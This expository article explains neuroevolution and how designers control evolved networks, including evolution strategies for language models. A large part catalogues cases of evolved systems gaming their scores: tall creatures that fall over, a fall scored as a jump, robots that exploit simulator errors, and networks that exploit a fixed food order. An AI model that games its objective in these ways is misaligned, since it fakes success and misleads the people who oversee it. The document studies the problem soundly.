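# Evolving neural networks without fully specifying their behaviour: designer control and unforeseen behaviour

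## What an evolved neural network is and what its designer decides

Neuroevolution produces artificial neural networks by copying, mutating and selecting them over many generations. More familiar methods are to write a machine's rules as a program or to train a network by correcting its errors against known answers. Because the designer of an evolved network supplies neither rules nor answers, neuroevolution suits problems where nobody can say in advance what good behaviour looks like, but it can also produce behaviour that nobody had in mind.

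An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Its inputs are numbers, such as the readings of a robot's sensors, and its outputs are also numbers, such as the speed of each wheel. Numbers travel through the network along connections, and each connection multiplies what passes through it by its own weight. Units in the middle add up what reaches them, put the sum through a simple curve and send the result onward. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a chapter of the textbook by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, writes this as y = F(x, W), where x is the inputs, y is the outputs and W is the full list of weights. Once the wiring is fixed, W determines everything the network does.

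The usual way to find W is backpropagation, which calculates for every weight the direction in which a small change would reduce the error. This requires an error that has a slope with respect to the weights. Many tasks provide no such error, or only a result at the end, such as a lost game or a robot that fell over. *The Basics*, another chapter of the same book, explains that evolutionary methods need only some way of judging how good a candidate is.

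### One generation, step by step

All variants of the evolutionary algorithm start at random and then repeat the three steps that *Evolving the Behavior of Machines* (Mouret, 2020) lists: evaluation, selection and variation. Variation changes the genome, the inherited description from which the computer builds a network.

Take a toy robot on a straight track, with a lamp ten metres ahead. Its network has two inputs, the distance to the lamp and the length of the robot's last move, and one output, the length of its next move. There is no curve and no middle layer, so the whole genome is two weights:

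next move = w₁ × distance + w₂ × last move

The designer lets each robot make three moves, then scores it as ten minus its distance from the lamp in metres. The results for four random genomes follow.

| Controller | w₁ | w₂ | Metres from lamp after three moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.02 | 6.98 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.3 | 14.06 | −4.06 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 7.29 | 2.71 |

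A halves the remaining distance with every move. C has a negative first weight and backs away from the lamp. The selection rule keeps the top two, A and B, and the program deletes C and D. It then copies each survivor once and mutates each copy by adding a random number to one of its weights. If w₂ rises from 0 to 0.1 in A's copy and from 0.5 to 0.9 in B's copy, A's copy ends 0.70 metres from the lamp and scores 9.30, while B's copy ends 0.62 metres away and scores 9.38. These two copies and their parents form the second generation, and the loop begins again.

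Both mutations happened to help. B's offspring now leads, but it is still covering almost four metres per move when the scoring stops. A fourth move would carry it about three metres past the lamp, whereas A's offspring would settle within a quarter of a metre of it. Selection favours B's offspring, which cannot stop, because the score depends only on position after the third move. Behaviour that scores well under the written rules but defeats their purpose is called an exploit, and bigger systems produce far stranger ones.

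The designer of this toy example decided how a genome encodes a network, how mutation changes the genome, what environment the robots face, which robots reproduce, and whether robots can learn during their lives (these cannot). In practice, each decision has a range of options.

The simplest encoding is the one above, a list of weights for a network whose wiring never changes. NEAT (Neuroevolution of Augmenting Topologies) also evolves the wiring. It starts with inputs connected directly to outputs, and mutations then add units and connections. Other encodings store compact instructions that the computer follows to build the network. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, points out that a small change to the genome can cause a large change in behaviour, depending on the encoding.

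Mutation usually adds noise drawn from a bell curve, and the designer sets the curve's width or chooses a rule that adjusts it during the search. Some methods also mix two parents, but Mouret notes that most researchers who evolve only the weights leave this out, because a network's knowledge is spread across all its weights and splicing halves of two networks seldom combines their skills. For selection, the designer may keep the top fraction, as in the toy example, hold small random tournaments, or draw parents at random with better odds for higher scores. *The Basics* warns that keeping only the top fraction tends to converge fast and lose diversity.

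The environment includes details that can seem minor, such as the number of trials used to score each candidate. In one of the textbook's examples, a simulated two-legged walker with 24 inputs and four motors has to cross random terrain, and the task counts as solved when the walker averages more than 300 points over 100 trials. When each candidate was scored on a single trial, the best walker averaged only 220 to 230, because weak walkers could score well on easy terrain and be selected. With the same network and task, averaging 16 trials per candidate raised the result above 300 but took sixteen times as much computation.

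Mouret reports that evolved networks usually do not learn. Their weights stay fixed throughout each evaluation, and all improvement happens between generations. Evolution therefore sets the weights, sometimes the wiring, and through them the behaviour.

### Breeding and survival

The decision that most affects the designer's control is what determines which networks reproduce. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares the two main options to breeding and natural selection. A horse breeder who wants speed mates the fastest horses. Similarly, a designer can write a fitness function, a score that determines which networks reproduce. For a walking robot, the score might be the distance covered before falling.

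Survival selection, the digital counterpart of natural selection, likewise has no such score. Programs or creatures compete for something limited, such as food, processor time or memory, and those that persist and reproduce stay in the population. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) describes a current example in which neural networks steer agents around large grid worlds. The agents have no stated objective or reward signal, and must gather resources to survive and reproduce. One finding is that agents with vision evolve better foraging and attacking than agents without it.

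Under survival selection, the designer still decides what counts as food and which sensors an agent can have. In Taylor's account, any evolutionary system has to generate behaviour from a genome, evaluate it, and reproduce the successful agents with variation. Each of these processes can be imposed from outside or happen within the simulated world. A fitness function evaluates behaviour from outside, and the designer can rewrite it in a line of code. Under survival selection, evaluation arises from the world's own rules, so the designer can change it only by changing the world.

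Most engineering uses fitness functions, and so does the work that has lately brought neuroevolution to large language models. The textbook itself appeared in November 2025; Miikkulainen (2025), in *neuroevolution book*, a mailing-list announcement, calls it the first of its kind. Two months earlier Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, had reported tuning every weight of models with up to eight billion of them. An evolution strategy is a variant of the loop in which no individual copy survives. The program makes N noisy copies of one parent model, scores them, and moves the parent toward the noise that scored well:

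θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Rₙεₙ

Here θ is the parent's list of weights, εₙ is the noise added to copy n, Rₙ is that copy's score relative to the others, and α is the step size. Thirty copies per generation were enough to raise a three-billion-weight Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5% correct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. GRPO, a standard method that samples a group of answers and reinforces the better ones, reached at most 32.5%.

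*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) did not reproduce that lead. In its runs, evolution stayed behind GRPO, though within three or four percentage points. It attributes the discrepancy to possible mismatches in implementation, settings or scoring. The size of the advantage is therefore in doubt, but not that the method works at this scale. The forgetting in the title is the loss of earlier abilities. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), summing up the dispute, attributes this loss to larger and less sparse changes to the weights. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports the opposite tendency, with fewer questions lost under evolution than under reinforcement learning. The two findings could both be right, because *Beyond the Best Guess* counted losses on mathematics problems, the kind of task the models had trained on.

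Other work has made evolution faster and applied it to larger models, with the designer writing the score in every case. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, build each mutation from two thin matrices instead of one full one, which made training about a hundred times faster for billion-weight models and allowed populations above a million. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, then cut the number of evaluations per mutation from two to one. They tested this in fourteen settings, with models of up to 14 billion weights, and found eleven improvements and no significant loss. According to *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), larger models need smaller populations, and evolved models are more likely than models trained with GRPO to get a problem right at least once in many attempts. *Population-Based Post-Training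 for Large Language Models* (November 2026) applied selection and mutation to a population of models during training. Increasing the population from 8 to 16 members raised the best validation accuracy on a set of puzzles from 80.35% to 82.10%.

### Fitness and reward

The word "reward" appears throughout this literature, often for the same numbers as fitness, but the two do different jobs. Fitness determines which genomes are copied into the next generation, and the individual that received it does not benefit. Reward acts within a lifetime. A learning network uses it to adjust itself, so that it does more of whatever came before the reward. Learning this way, by trial and a running score, is called reinforcement learning. Mouret defines a network's fitness as the sum of its rewards over an episode, but the program only adds those rewards up, and the network does not learn from them.

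*Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) combines evolution and learning in one experiment. Each of 150 agents inherits a network and learns from reward for 1,000 episodes. Its fitness is its average reward over 100 further episodes. The top 15 agents become parents, and the next generation consists of the best two, unchanged, and 148 offspring. This repeats for 400 generations. Offspring inherit variations on the weights their parents started with, not the weights their parents learned, so selection favours starting weights from which agents learn well.

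In that experiment, the researchers wrote the reward. An assigned reward like this is a learning signal that the designer defines for a task and can change at will. An intrinsic reward comes from the network's own inherited machinery, and no designer set it for a task. The idea is modelled on animals. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe primary rewards as ones that evolution hard-wired because they bore on reproductive success, and they include the rewards of exploration and play as well as food. Evolution can shape a reward that guides a creature's learning throughout its life, without anyone choosing what the creature should want.

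Much of the machine-learning literature uses "intrinsic" in a different sense, for a curiosity bonus that the designer writes to reward novelty or surprise, for example by rewarding the agent whenever it wrongly predicts what comes next. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) calls a reward intrinsic if the agent can compute it from its own observations alone. That definition covers both curiosity and empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions determine what happens next (a square from which four moves lead to four different squares scores two bits). Within a few lines, Belikov also uses the other sense of the word, remarking that nature defines no reward function and that evolution must have produced some kind of inner preferences.

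Hunger is clearly an intrinsic reward by the definition above. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, instead classes it as internal but extrinsic, because a hungry animal acts for the food and not for the satisfaction of the activity. The origin of a reward signal cannot determine whether it is intrinsic or extrinsic, since, as Singh and colleagues observe, all of an animal's reward signals originate inside the animal. They conclude that no hard line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward in computational terms.

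Designer control depends on who chose the reward signal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) contrasts AI research, where the engineer provides the reward function, with biology, where it comes from evolution across generations. A curiosity bonus is also the engineer's choice. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, objects that with such a bonus somebody has already decided that the agent should explore above all else. The engineer can also reduce the bonus or turn it off, but there is no equivalent setting for a preference that evolved.

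### Three levels of incentive

The selection rule can therefore fail to capture what the designer wants, and the evolved creature can fail to pursue what the rule rewards. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three levels. The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes to get, including safety. The explicit incentive is the pressure that drives the search. Agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if those agents can learn.

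The toy robot shows the first gap. The ideal objective was a robot that goes to the lamp and stays there, but the explicit incentive was closeness to the lamp after three moves, and the two had diverged by the second generation. The robot has no agent incentive, because it cannot learn and its two weights only encode reflexes. If it could learn and had inherited a reward for brightness on its sensor, it would seek the lamp in a dark room. It might well seek the window in a sunny room, even though every ancestor was selected for approaching lamps.

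Ecoffet and colleagues make the same point with human appetite. Hunger helped our ancestors survive by making them take in energy, yet in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation. The researchers expect the first gap, between the ideal objective and the explicit incentive, to be wider in open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new things instead of stopping at a solution. In ordinary optimisation the two nearly match, as when someone who wants an accurate classifier selects for accuracy. In open-ended search, a designer might select for survival in the hope that intelligence will emerge, without knowing that it will.

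They do not treat every gap between what was selected for and what evolved as a fault. Human desires diverge from the pressure to reproduce, and most of what people value, such as justice, love and creative work, would be waste if reproduction were the only goal. This divergence is not a fault if the ideal objective is beneficial intelligence, which they assign to evolution for the sake of the argument. A designer who had wanted descendants, and selected for them, would have to count birth control as a failure.

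## Why evolved behaviour cannot be read off the design

Even if a selection rule matches exactly what the designer wants, the designer may not know how the evolved network will satisfy it. One reason is that selection acts only on results, so a network with a high score has offspring regardless of how it earned that score.

### A circuit that needed its disconnected parts

The best-documented example is an electronic circuit, not a neural network. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how Thompson evolved it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner of the chip's grid of logic cells, each linked to its four neighbours. An 1,800-bit genome determined what each cell computed and where it sent the result.

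The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding the output at five volts for one and at zero for the other. This is easy with a clock or a timing component, but Thompson supplied neither, and many people thought it could not be done without one. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, so the circuit had to time waves that last about a hundred thousand times longer than that.

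In each generation the equipment tested 50 circuits on the real chip. Every circuit received ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, and an instrument added up the output voltage during each burst. The score was

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ Σ i(1 kHz) − k₂ Σ i(10 kHz) |

where i is the instrument's reading for one burst. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. The vertical bars discard the sign, so either tone could be the high one. Nothing in the formula refers to logic, cells or wires.

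The best of the random starting circuits put out a constant five volts. After 220 generations, the best circuit roughly copied its input. For many generations after that, the output showed waveforms that Thompson thought a digital designer would find absurd. By about generation 4,100, the circuit switched cleanly between two voltages.

Thompson then froze cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and only 32 of the hundred did. Some of these had no wired path to the output. Freezing one of them badly damaged performance, even though no neighbouring cell used its result. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

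Engineers deliberately avoid effects like these. They divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts can affect each other, so that they can understand the system. A clock signal is one such restriction. Evolution on a real chip can work without these restrictions because it tests each circuit as a whole.

The drawback was that the circuit was fitted to the conditions in which it evolved. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip, the former best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfection there, and a further hundred generations restored perfect performance. Thompson also found that the circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree Celsius range in which the population had evolved, and that its output flickered when the chip was hotter or colder. Lehman and colleagues make it sound more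 fragile than this when they write that it worked only in the temperature conditions of the lab.

Evolved neural networks can also behave in ways their designers did not foresee. In a case from 1996 that Lehman and colleagues retell, researchers were evolving networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target, and scored them only on whether the arm arrived. The search took five times as long as before because a bug had disabled the arm's main motor. The networks still got the arm to the target, by turning the elbow slowly the other way and then whipping it back so that inertia swung the whole robot round.

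### Solutions that people do not look for

Lehman and colleagues describe a research team that wanted a six-legged robot to recover from damage within two minutes and found a gait it had thought impossible. The team first used evolution in simulation to build a large collection of gaits from which a damaged robot could choose. The team described each gait by the fraction of time each of the six feet touched the ground, and the search kept the fastest gait it found for every combination of these six numbers.

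One combination was zero ground contact for all six feet. The researchers assumed that this entry would stay empty because they were thinking of whole legs, but the measurement covered only the feet. When the search filled the entry, the video showed a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The measurement skipped the first few tenths of a second, so the moment before the flip did not count.

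Lehman and colleagues count this gait as a legitimate solution, and a robot with six damaged feet could use it. The same gait would have been an exploit if the team had wanted a robot that stays upright, because only the designer's purpose distinguishes a solution from an exploit.

People tend to try solutions that they can explain, whereas a search by random variation is more likely to find solutions that many different genomes produce. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici found this with small robots that had two wheels and two light sensors. The textbook way to make such a robot approach a light is to let each sensor drive the wheel on the opposite side. Watson and Ficici evolved the strengths of the connections to see whether this solution would appear. Some robots reversed into the light, and others reached it by spinning in loops. Spinning occupied an extremely large part of the space of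 possible genomes, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance and occupies a tiny part. Although spinning looked inefficient, it was also more robust. It kept working at high motor speeds, coped better with differences between individual robots and left them stuck in corners less often.

### From genome to behaviour

The genome is only one of the things that determine behaviour. Taylor writes the step from one to the other as

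p = M_L(g, cₐ, c_b)

Here p is the body and behaviour, g is the genome, L is the fixed laws of the world, cₐ is the non-living surroundings and c_b is the other organisms nearby. M is whatever process produces p from the other four. When Thompson moved the circuit to a different patch of silicon, g stayed the same but the score fell, because the new patch had slightly different delays and capacitances.

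Even in fixed surroundings, the size of a genetic change is a poor guide to the size of its effect. If the toy robot from the previous section has a second weight of zero, and distance counts as negative once the robot has passed the lamp, each move multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − w₁. Raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.7 hardly matters, since the robot settles at the lamp either way. Raising it by the same amount from 1.9 to 2.1 changes the multiplier from −0.9 to −1.1. Both robots swing back and forth across the lamp, but after fifty moves the first is about five centimetres from it and the second is more than a kilometre away.

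A stranger example comes from Avida, a platform on which short self-copying programs compete. Reviewers of a paper noticed that its data fell into two groups. Some populations had genomes near the original length of 50 instructions, and others had genomes about twice as long. The original program copies itself in a loop, one instruction at a time, and after each copy it checks whether that instruction was the last. A mutation had put a second copy instruction into the loop, so the check came only after every two copies. This doubled the genome if the program had an odd number of instructions. A program of five instructions, for example, copies the fifth and then the first again before it checks, so it misses the end. On the second pass the check falls on the fifth instruction, and the loop stops after copying ten. If the number of instructions is even, the check still falls at the end of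 the first pass and the length stays the same.

Parts can also change their use. According to a leading theory, feathers first helped dinosaurs regulate their temperature and were only later used for flight. Biologists call this exaptation. Exaptation makes evolved behaviour harder to predict because a part's current use does not show what it will do once circumstances change.

Something similar happened in Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that Tom Ray built in 1990. Programs in Tierra contain templates, short patterns that mark where a jump instruction should go. A program can use them to find its own routines, but a matching template may also lie in a neighbour's code. Some programs soon lost their own copying routine and ran a neighbour's instead. These parasites were shorter, so copying them took fewer instructions. Ray had expected to tinker for perhaps years before anything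 interesting happened, but a complex ecology evolved in the first run that did not crash.

Taylor explains why such shifts are rarer in software than in nature. A physical component has mechanical, electrical and chemical properties, so selection for one also brings in the others, which can then be put to another use. Most simulated components have only the few properties that a programmer gave them. Thompson's circuit evolved on real silicon, so evolution could use physical properties that no programmer had specified.

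A designer can calculate the toy robot's outcome in advance, since one multiplication rule gives its position after any number of moves. Lehman and colleagues point to a result from theoretical computer science, going back to Alan Turing, that for many programs nobody can predict the outcome without running them. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but not a shortcut for a particular evolutionary run. Anyone who claims to have such a shortcut must show that it works, though, and a large network in a world full of other agents has no rule as simple as the robot's factor of 1 − w₁. The designer would face the same difficulty without randomness. A computer that starts its random-number generator from the same number, called the seed, repeats a run exactly, but the designer still has to run it once to learn what it does.

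### What a collection of anecdotes can prove

Many of the cases above come from one collection, and the way it came about limits what it can prove. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, representing the work of over 50 researchers. They sorted them into four categories:

- misspecified fitness functions, where the score rewards something other than what the designer meant
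- unintended debugging, where evolved programs exploit unknown faults in software or hardware
- valid solutions that exceed expectations, such as walking on elbows
- convergence with biology, such as the doubled genomes and the parasites

The collection shows that surprises occur in many kinds of system and happen to experienced people. It gives no rate, because nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Contributors sent in their most striking stories, and the organisers then picked what they call the "greatest hits". They conclude that surprise is common, which may well be true, but a sample chosen this way can't establish it. The published literature is biased in the other direction, because researchers often treat a surprise as a nuisance, fix the bug and publish only the final runs. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners about how often they are surprised, which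 would at least provide a denominator for estimating the rate.

A survey would still measure researchers' expectations as much as the systems' behaviour. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, which they accept is subjective. They report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions but still get odd results from new simulations. Because of hindsight bias, people who already know an outcome also overestimate how predictable it was. Once someone has seen the video, it seems obvious that a rule about feet permits walking on elbows, but the team that built the robot did not think of it.

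### Running evolution again

Repeated runs show how predictable evolution is without relying on anyone's expectations. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed the idea in 1989 as a thought experiment, "replaying life's tape", and doubted that anything like humans would evolve a second time. In *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape*, Bundy (2021) writes that adaptation through selection, chance through random variation, and history through inheritance interact in any such replay. If adaptation dominates, the runs should end up alike.

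In a 1998 experiment reported in *Replaying the Tape*, Taylor and Hallam ran a digital world called Cosmos nineteen times. Each run used the same settings and began with the same 64 ancestor programs on the same grid. Only the random seed differed. The programs had to gather energy and copy themselves, and at most 800 could be alive at once. Taylor and Hallam tracked twelve measures over 300,000 time steps.

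Five of these were similar in nearly every run: population size, age at death, the rate of execution errors, and the numbers of faithful and faulty copies per program. The design of the world caused some of this regularity. Deaths clustered at multiples of about 130 time steps, roughly the time a program needed to copy itself, because the population kept reaching its size limit and then refilling. The other seven measures, including program length, copying time and the number of program types, diverged between runs. On average, a run differed significantly from a third to a half of the others.

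Taylor and Hallam then compared how much each measure changed from one sampling point to the next, instead of comparing its absolute value, and almost all the significant differences disappeared. They concluded that all the runs behave in the same general way from moment to moment, but that small differences accumulate into different outcomes. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because each comparison used only ten sampling points per run and could have missed real differences. The original differences in program length are also doubtful, since they disappeared under a stricter statistical threshold, although many of those in diversity remained.

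Taylor and Hallam also derived a rule of thumb for how many runs an experiment needs. If a rerun has at most a two-thirds chance of matching the original, then the probability that n reruns all match is at most (2/3)ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 8, so an experimenter needs nine runs in all to be fairly confident of seeing more than one kind of outcome. They expected the rule to hold for similar platforms but not for biology, and noted that Cosmos programs interact very little. More interaction could either increase or reduce the role of chance.

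Different runs can also evolve the same function but carry it out differently. Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study the evolution of EQU, the most complex function in that environment, which tests whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. EQU evolved in about half of the populations, in a different form each time, using 17 to 43 instructions. Several of the successful lineages had passed through harmful mutations, two of which cut fitness in half, so their scores at that point would have been a poor guide to their later success.

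Because of its history, one population can repeatedly reach an outcome that another does not. In a digital-genetics model called Aevol, researchers evolved organisms that released a substance useful to their neighbours, and then increased the fitness penalty for making it. Most populations soon stopped making it, but some never did, even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times from the same starting population. In these populations, the genes for the substance often overlapped with genes essential to metabolism, so a mutation that removed one was likely to destroy the other. Someone who knew only about the higher penalty would have wrongly predicted that these populations would stop, but examining their genomes could have led to the correct prediction.

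The influence of history also depends on how much the environment changes. In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004), Wagenaar and Adami let populations adapt to one environment and then moved copies of them to another. Adaptation contributed most to the result, and history less, when the two environments differed greatly. If the environments were similar, adaptation was slower and the effects of history were clearer.

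The largest body of evidence comes from living organisms. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species, mostly microbes. Replicate populations tend to evolve similar overall fitness, but their traits diverge, and the underlying genetic changes diverge even more. The longest experiment in the survey has followed twelve populations of *E. coli*, all founded from one clone, for more than 65,000 generations. All twelve evolved higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells. Mutations often occurred in the same genes but rarely at the same position. Most of the populations reached very similar fitness in the conditions of the experiment, yet they vary considerably when tested on other foods.

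That last result is the most troubling for anyone breeding networks. Candidates with the same score can behave differently as soon as conditions change, and their scores can't be used to predict this. The evidence comes from bacteria, but Thompson's population of circuits was similar. The circuit that scored best on one patch of silicon was not the best on the next.

After more than 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations also evolved the ability to grow on citrate, which had been in the medium all along. The other eleven never did. To find out whether this was a single rare accident, researchers restarted the population from frozen samples taken at 16 points in its past and replayed its evolution thousands of times. The ability evolved again only in replays that began from generation 20,000 or later. It had been made possible by earlier mutations that had spread for other reasons.

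In WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*, a university news report on the review, Losos says that collecting more cases on either side is of little use, and that the question now is why evolution converges in some cases and not in others. Part of the answer may lie in how fitness varies across possible genomes, which Blount and colleagues describe as a landscape where height stands for fitness. If the landscape has a single peak, selection drives every population up it, but if it has many, the outcome depends on where a population starts and which mutations come first. Laboratory replays also suggest that populations converge less readily the longer they have evolved apart.

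How far this applies to current systems is uncertain. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues found that earlier work on chance and contingency in digital evolution had not covered safety or recent open-ended algorithms. They proposed running a search for a fixed time, splitting it into copies with different random seeds, and measuring how much the copies diverge. This would show a designer which features of the outcome a given setup controls and which it leaves to chance.

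### Unexpected, or missing from the description

Even a complete set of replays can record only the features someone has chosen to measure. Taylor, extending a scheme by Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues, therefore classifies novelty by how it relates to a description of the system rather than by how surprising it is. The description has two layers, a model of the system and the concepts from which such models can be built.

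Exploratory novelty fits the existing model, as when a simulated creature has limbs of a new length. Expansive novelty requires a new model but no new concepts, as when legs evolve among creatures that had only slithered and the existing concepts already include moving forward over land. Transformational novelty requires a new concept, such as flight in a world where everything had stayed on the ground. Banzhaf and colleagues update the description after each discovery, so a second case of the same kind no longer counts as transformational. Taylor instead compares every novelty with the initial description, because each case can open up further possibilities.

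By these definitions, the elbow-walking robot was exploratory, because the team's table of gaits already had a place for its gait, even though the result astonished them. Thompson's circuit was transformational relative to a diagram of logic gates and wires, which cannot represent an influence between unconnected cells. Relative to a physicist's description of the silicon, it was only exploratory. Taylor says of physical systems in general that the laws of physics already allowed the extra possibilities, and that the novelty shows that the model was incomplete.

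The distinction matters for control because designers write their tests in the terms they use to describe the system. The robot's designers could have rejected every gait that turned the body upside down, if they had thought of it, but a designer who thinks only in gates and wires cannot write a test for electromagnetic coupling. Exploratory novelty can still be hard to foresee, because the space a model describes may be too large for any search to visit all its useful points within the lifetime of the universe.

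Taylor thinks most simulated worlds are too impoverished to produce much transformational novelty, and suggests either giving them richer laws or opening them to the outside. One example of an open world is a population of stock-trading agents that can find and use new data sources on the internet. Their designer would no longer have a complete list of the agents' possible inputs.

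## What happens when the designer sets the goal

Designers can choose the goal a network is evolved for even when they cannot foresee how it will behave. They set that goal through the fitness function, which is their strongest control because it ranks every candidate in every generation. But selection acts only on results, so anything a designer wanted but left out of the fitness function does not affect which networks reproduce.

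Many formulas have a loophole, and Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting it is often simpler than doing what the designer intended. They think this mismatch is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people. The same problem in human affairs is called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide to what it stood for once people are under pressure to improve it.

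### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, evolved creatures made of jointed blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. The genome described both the body and the network that moved its joints. A typical population had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived each generation. Sims scored land creatures on their average ground speed over a simulated life of ten seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion. Lehman and colleagues recount that the creatures instead evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over. Some added a somersault, which kept them moving a little longer.

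A rough calculation shows why tall bodies scored so well. If a straight pole tips over without its foot slipping, its centre lands half the pole's height to one side. Over ten seconds, that gives a four-metre pole an average speed of 0.2 metres per second and a five-metre pole 0.25, so every mutation that lengthens the body raises the score, whatever the network does. Walking does not improve this steadily, because it needs a leg, a joint and a rhythm that suits both, and a creature that lacks any of these goes nowhere. Even a creature that shuffles at 0.1 metres per second loses to the poles, so the program deletes it before later mutations can improve the shuffle.

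Sims changed the test so that height no longer helped. Before timing began, the simulation ran without friction or muscle force until the creature's centre of mass had sunk to a stable height, so a tall creature started its trial lying on the ground. After this change, Sims evolved creatures that crawled, hopped and dragged themselves along.

### A repaired score with a new loophole

Peter Krcah, working later with a different simulator, bred similar creatures to jump as high as possible. At first, he scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. Occasionally, the winner was a motionless tower, because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

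Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A tower gains nothing from this rule, because its bottom block stays where it is. In the next experiments some creatures were extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times better. According to Lehman and colleagues, the reason became clear only when somebody watched them. The body was a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air. Because the foot had started as the lowest block, the fall was scored as an enormous jump.

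The new rule had closed the old loophole, but tall bodies still won. A third rule could score the height of the lowest block at each moment, so that a creature with its head on the floor would get nothing. A creature on long, light stilts might exploit that rule too, by folding them up so quickly that every block was briefly high off the ground before the body had fallen far.

### Energy from nowhere

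In both of these cases the simulated physics was sound, and a real pole would fall over too. Other exploits depend on faults in the simulator. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, made of many small cells, to move across the ground. Their simulator advanced time in small steps and, to save computation, used longer steps for robots with fewer cells.

Lehman and colleagues report that the robots shrank to a handful of cells, which made the simulation's time steps long. The lowest cells could then sink into the ground before the program checked for a collision. The program corrected the error by pushing them upward, which supplied energy that no muscle had produced, and the robots used it to vibrate rapidly across the floor. A cell falling at one metre per second sinks a millimetre in a step of one thousandth of a second, but a centimetre in a step ten times as long. If the correction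 acts like a spring, sinking ten times as deep releases a hundred times as much energy.

Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the program calculated its steps. They did not need to change the score. It rewarded locomotion, and the robots did move, though only in a simulation with incorrect physics.

Sims had met the same kind of fault in water, where creatures twitched small body parts so fast that the simulator's errors in each time step added up to thrust. Sims mentions video outtakes of such cheats in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They called for forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the program treated as a perfectly gentle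 landing.

### Networks that ignored the food

A test can contain a pattern that its designer never noticed, even when the score and the simulator are both sound. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) examined how networks can learn something new without losing what they learned before. The study evolved networks whose connections could change during their lifetimes, and presented each network with a series of items to eat or ignore. Half the items were nutritious and half were poisonous. The program reassigned which were which for each lifetime, so no genome could encode the answer. A network had to learn which items to eat by trying them and remembering the reward or punishment that followed.

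The researchers had blocked one shortcut in advance, but Lehman and colleagues report that the networks evolved to use another. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and used almost none of their sensory input. Because food and poison arrived in strict alternation, a network could score well without identifying either, by following a rule like "eat unless the last item brought a reward". Such a network eats the food, receives the reward, skips the poison, receives no signal and eats again, so it never makes a mistake.

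Ellefsen and colleagues fixed this by shuffling the items. In the published experiment, a network sees four items a day in random order, two nutritious and two poisonous. Eating everything or nothing earns 0.5, and a perfect record earns 1.0. The alternation rule would earn about 0.54, hardly better than eating everything. They also averaged each network's score over four lifetimes with different poisons, and ran evolution for 20,000 generations. This time the networks learned. Their median score was 0.78, or 0.94 when selection also favoured fewer connections, which had been the point of the study.

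Fixed terrain can have the same effect as a fixed order. In *Co-evolving morphology and control of soft robots using a single genome* (2022), simulated robots had to cross uneven ground that was identical in every run and generation. They evolved jumps that always landed on the same spots. Their scores couldn't show whether they could cross other rough ground.

Each fault needs a different repair, and where a behaviour stops working usually shows which fault caused it. Sims's poles would fall over anywhere, so the score had to change. Cheney's robots would lie still on a real floor, which points to the simulator. The alternating networks were rightly rewarded for eating food and avoiding poison, but they failed as soon as the order changed, which points to the order used during evolution.

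### Repairs and further exploits

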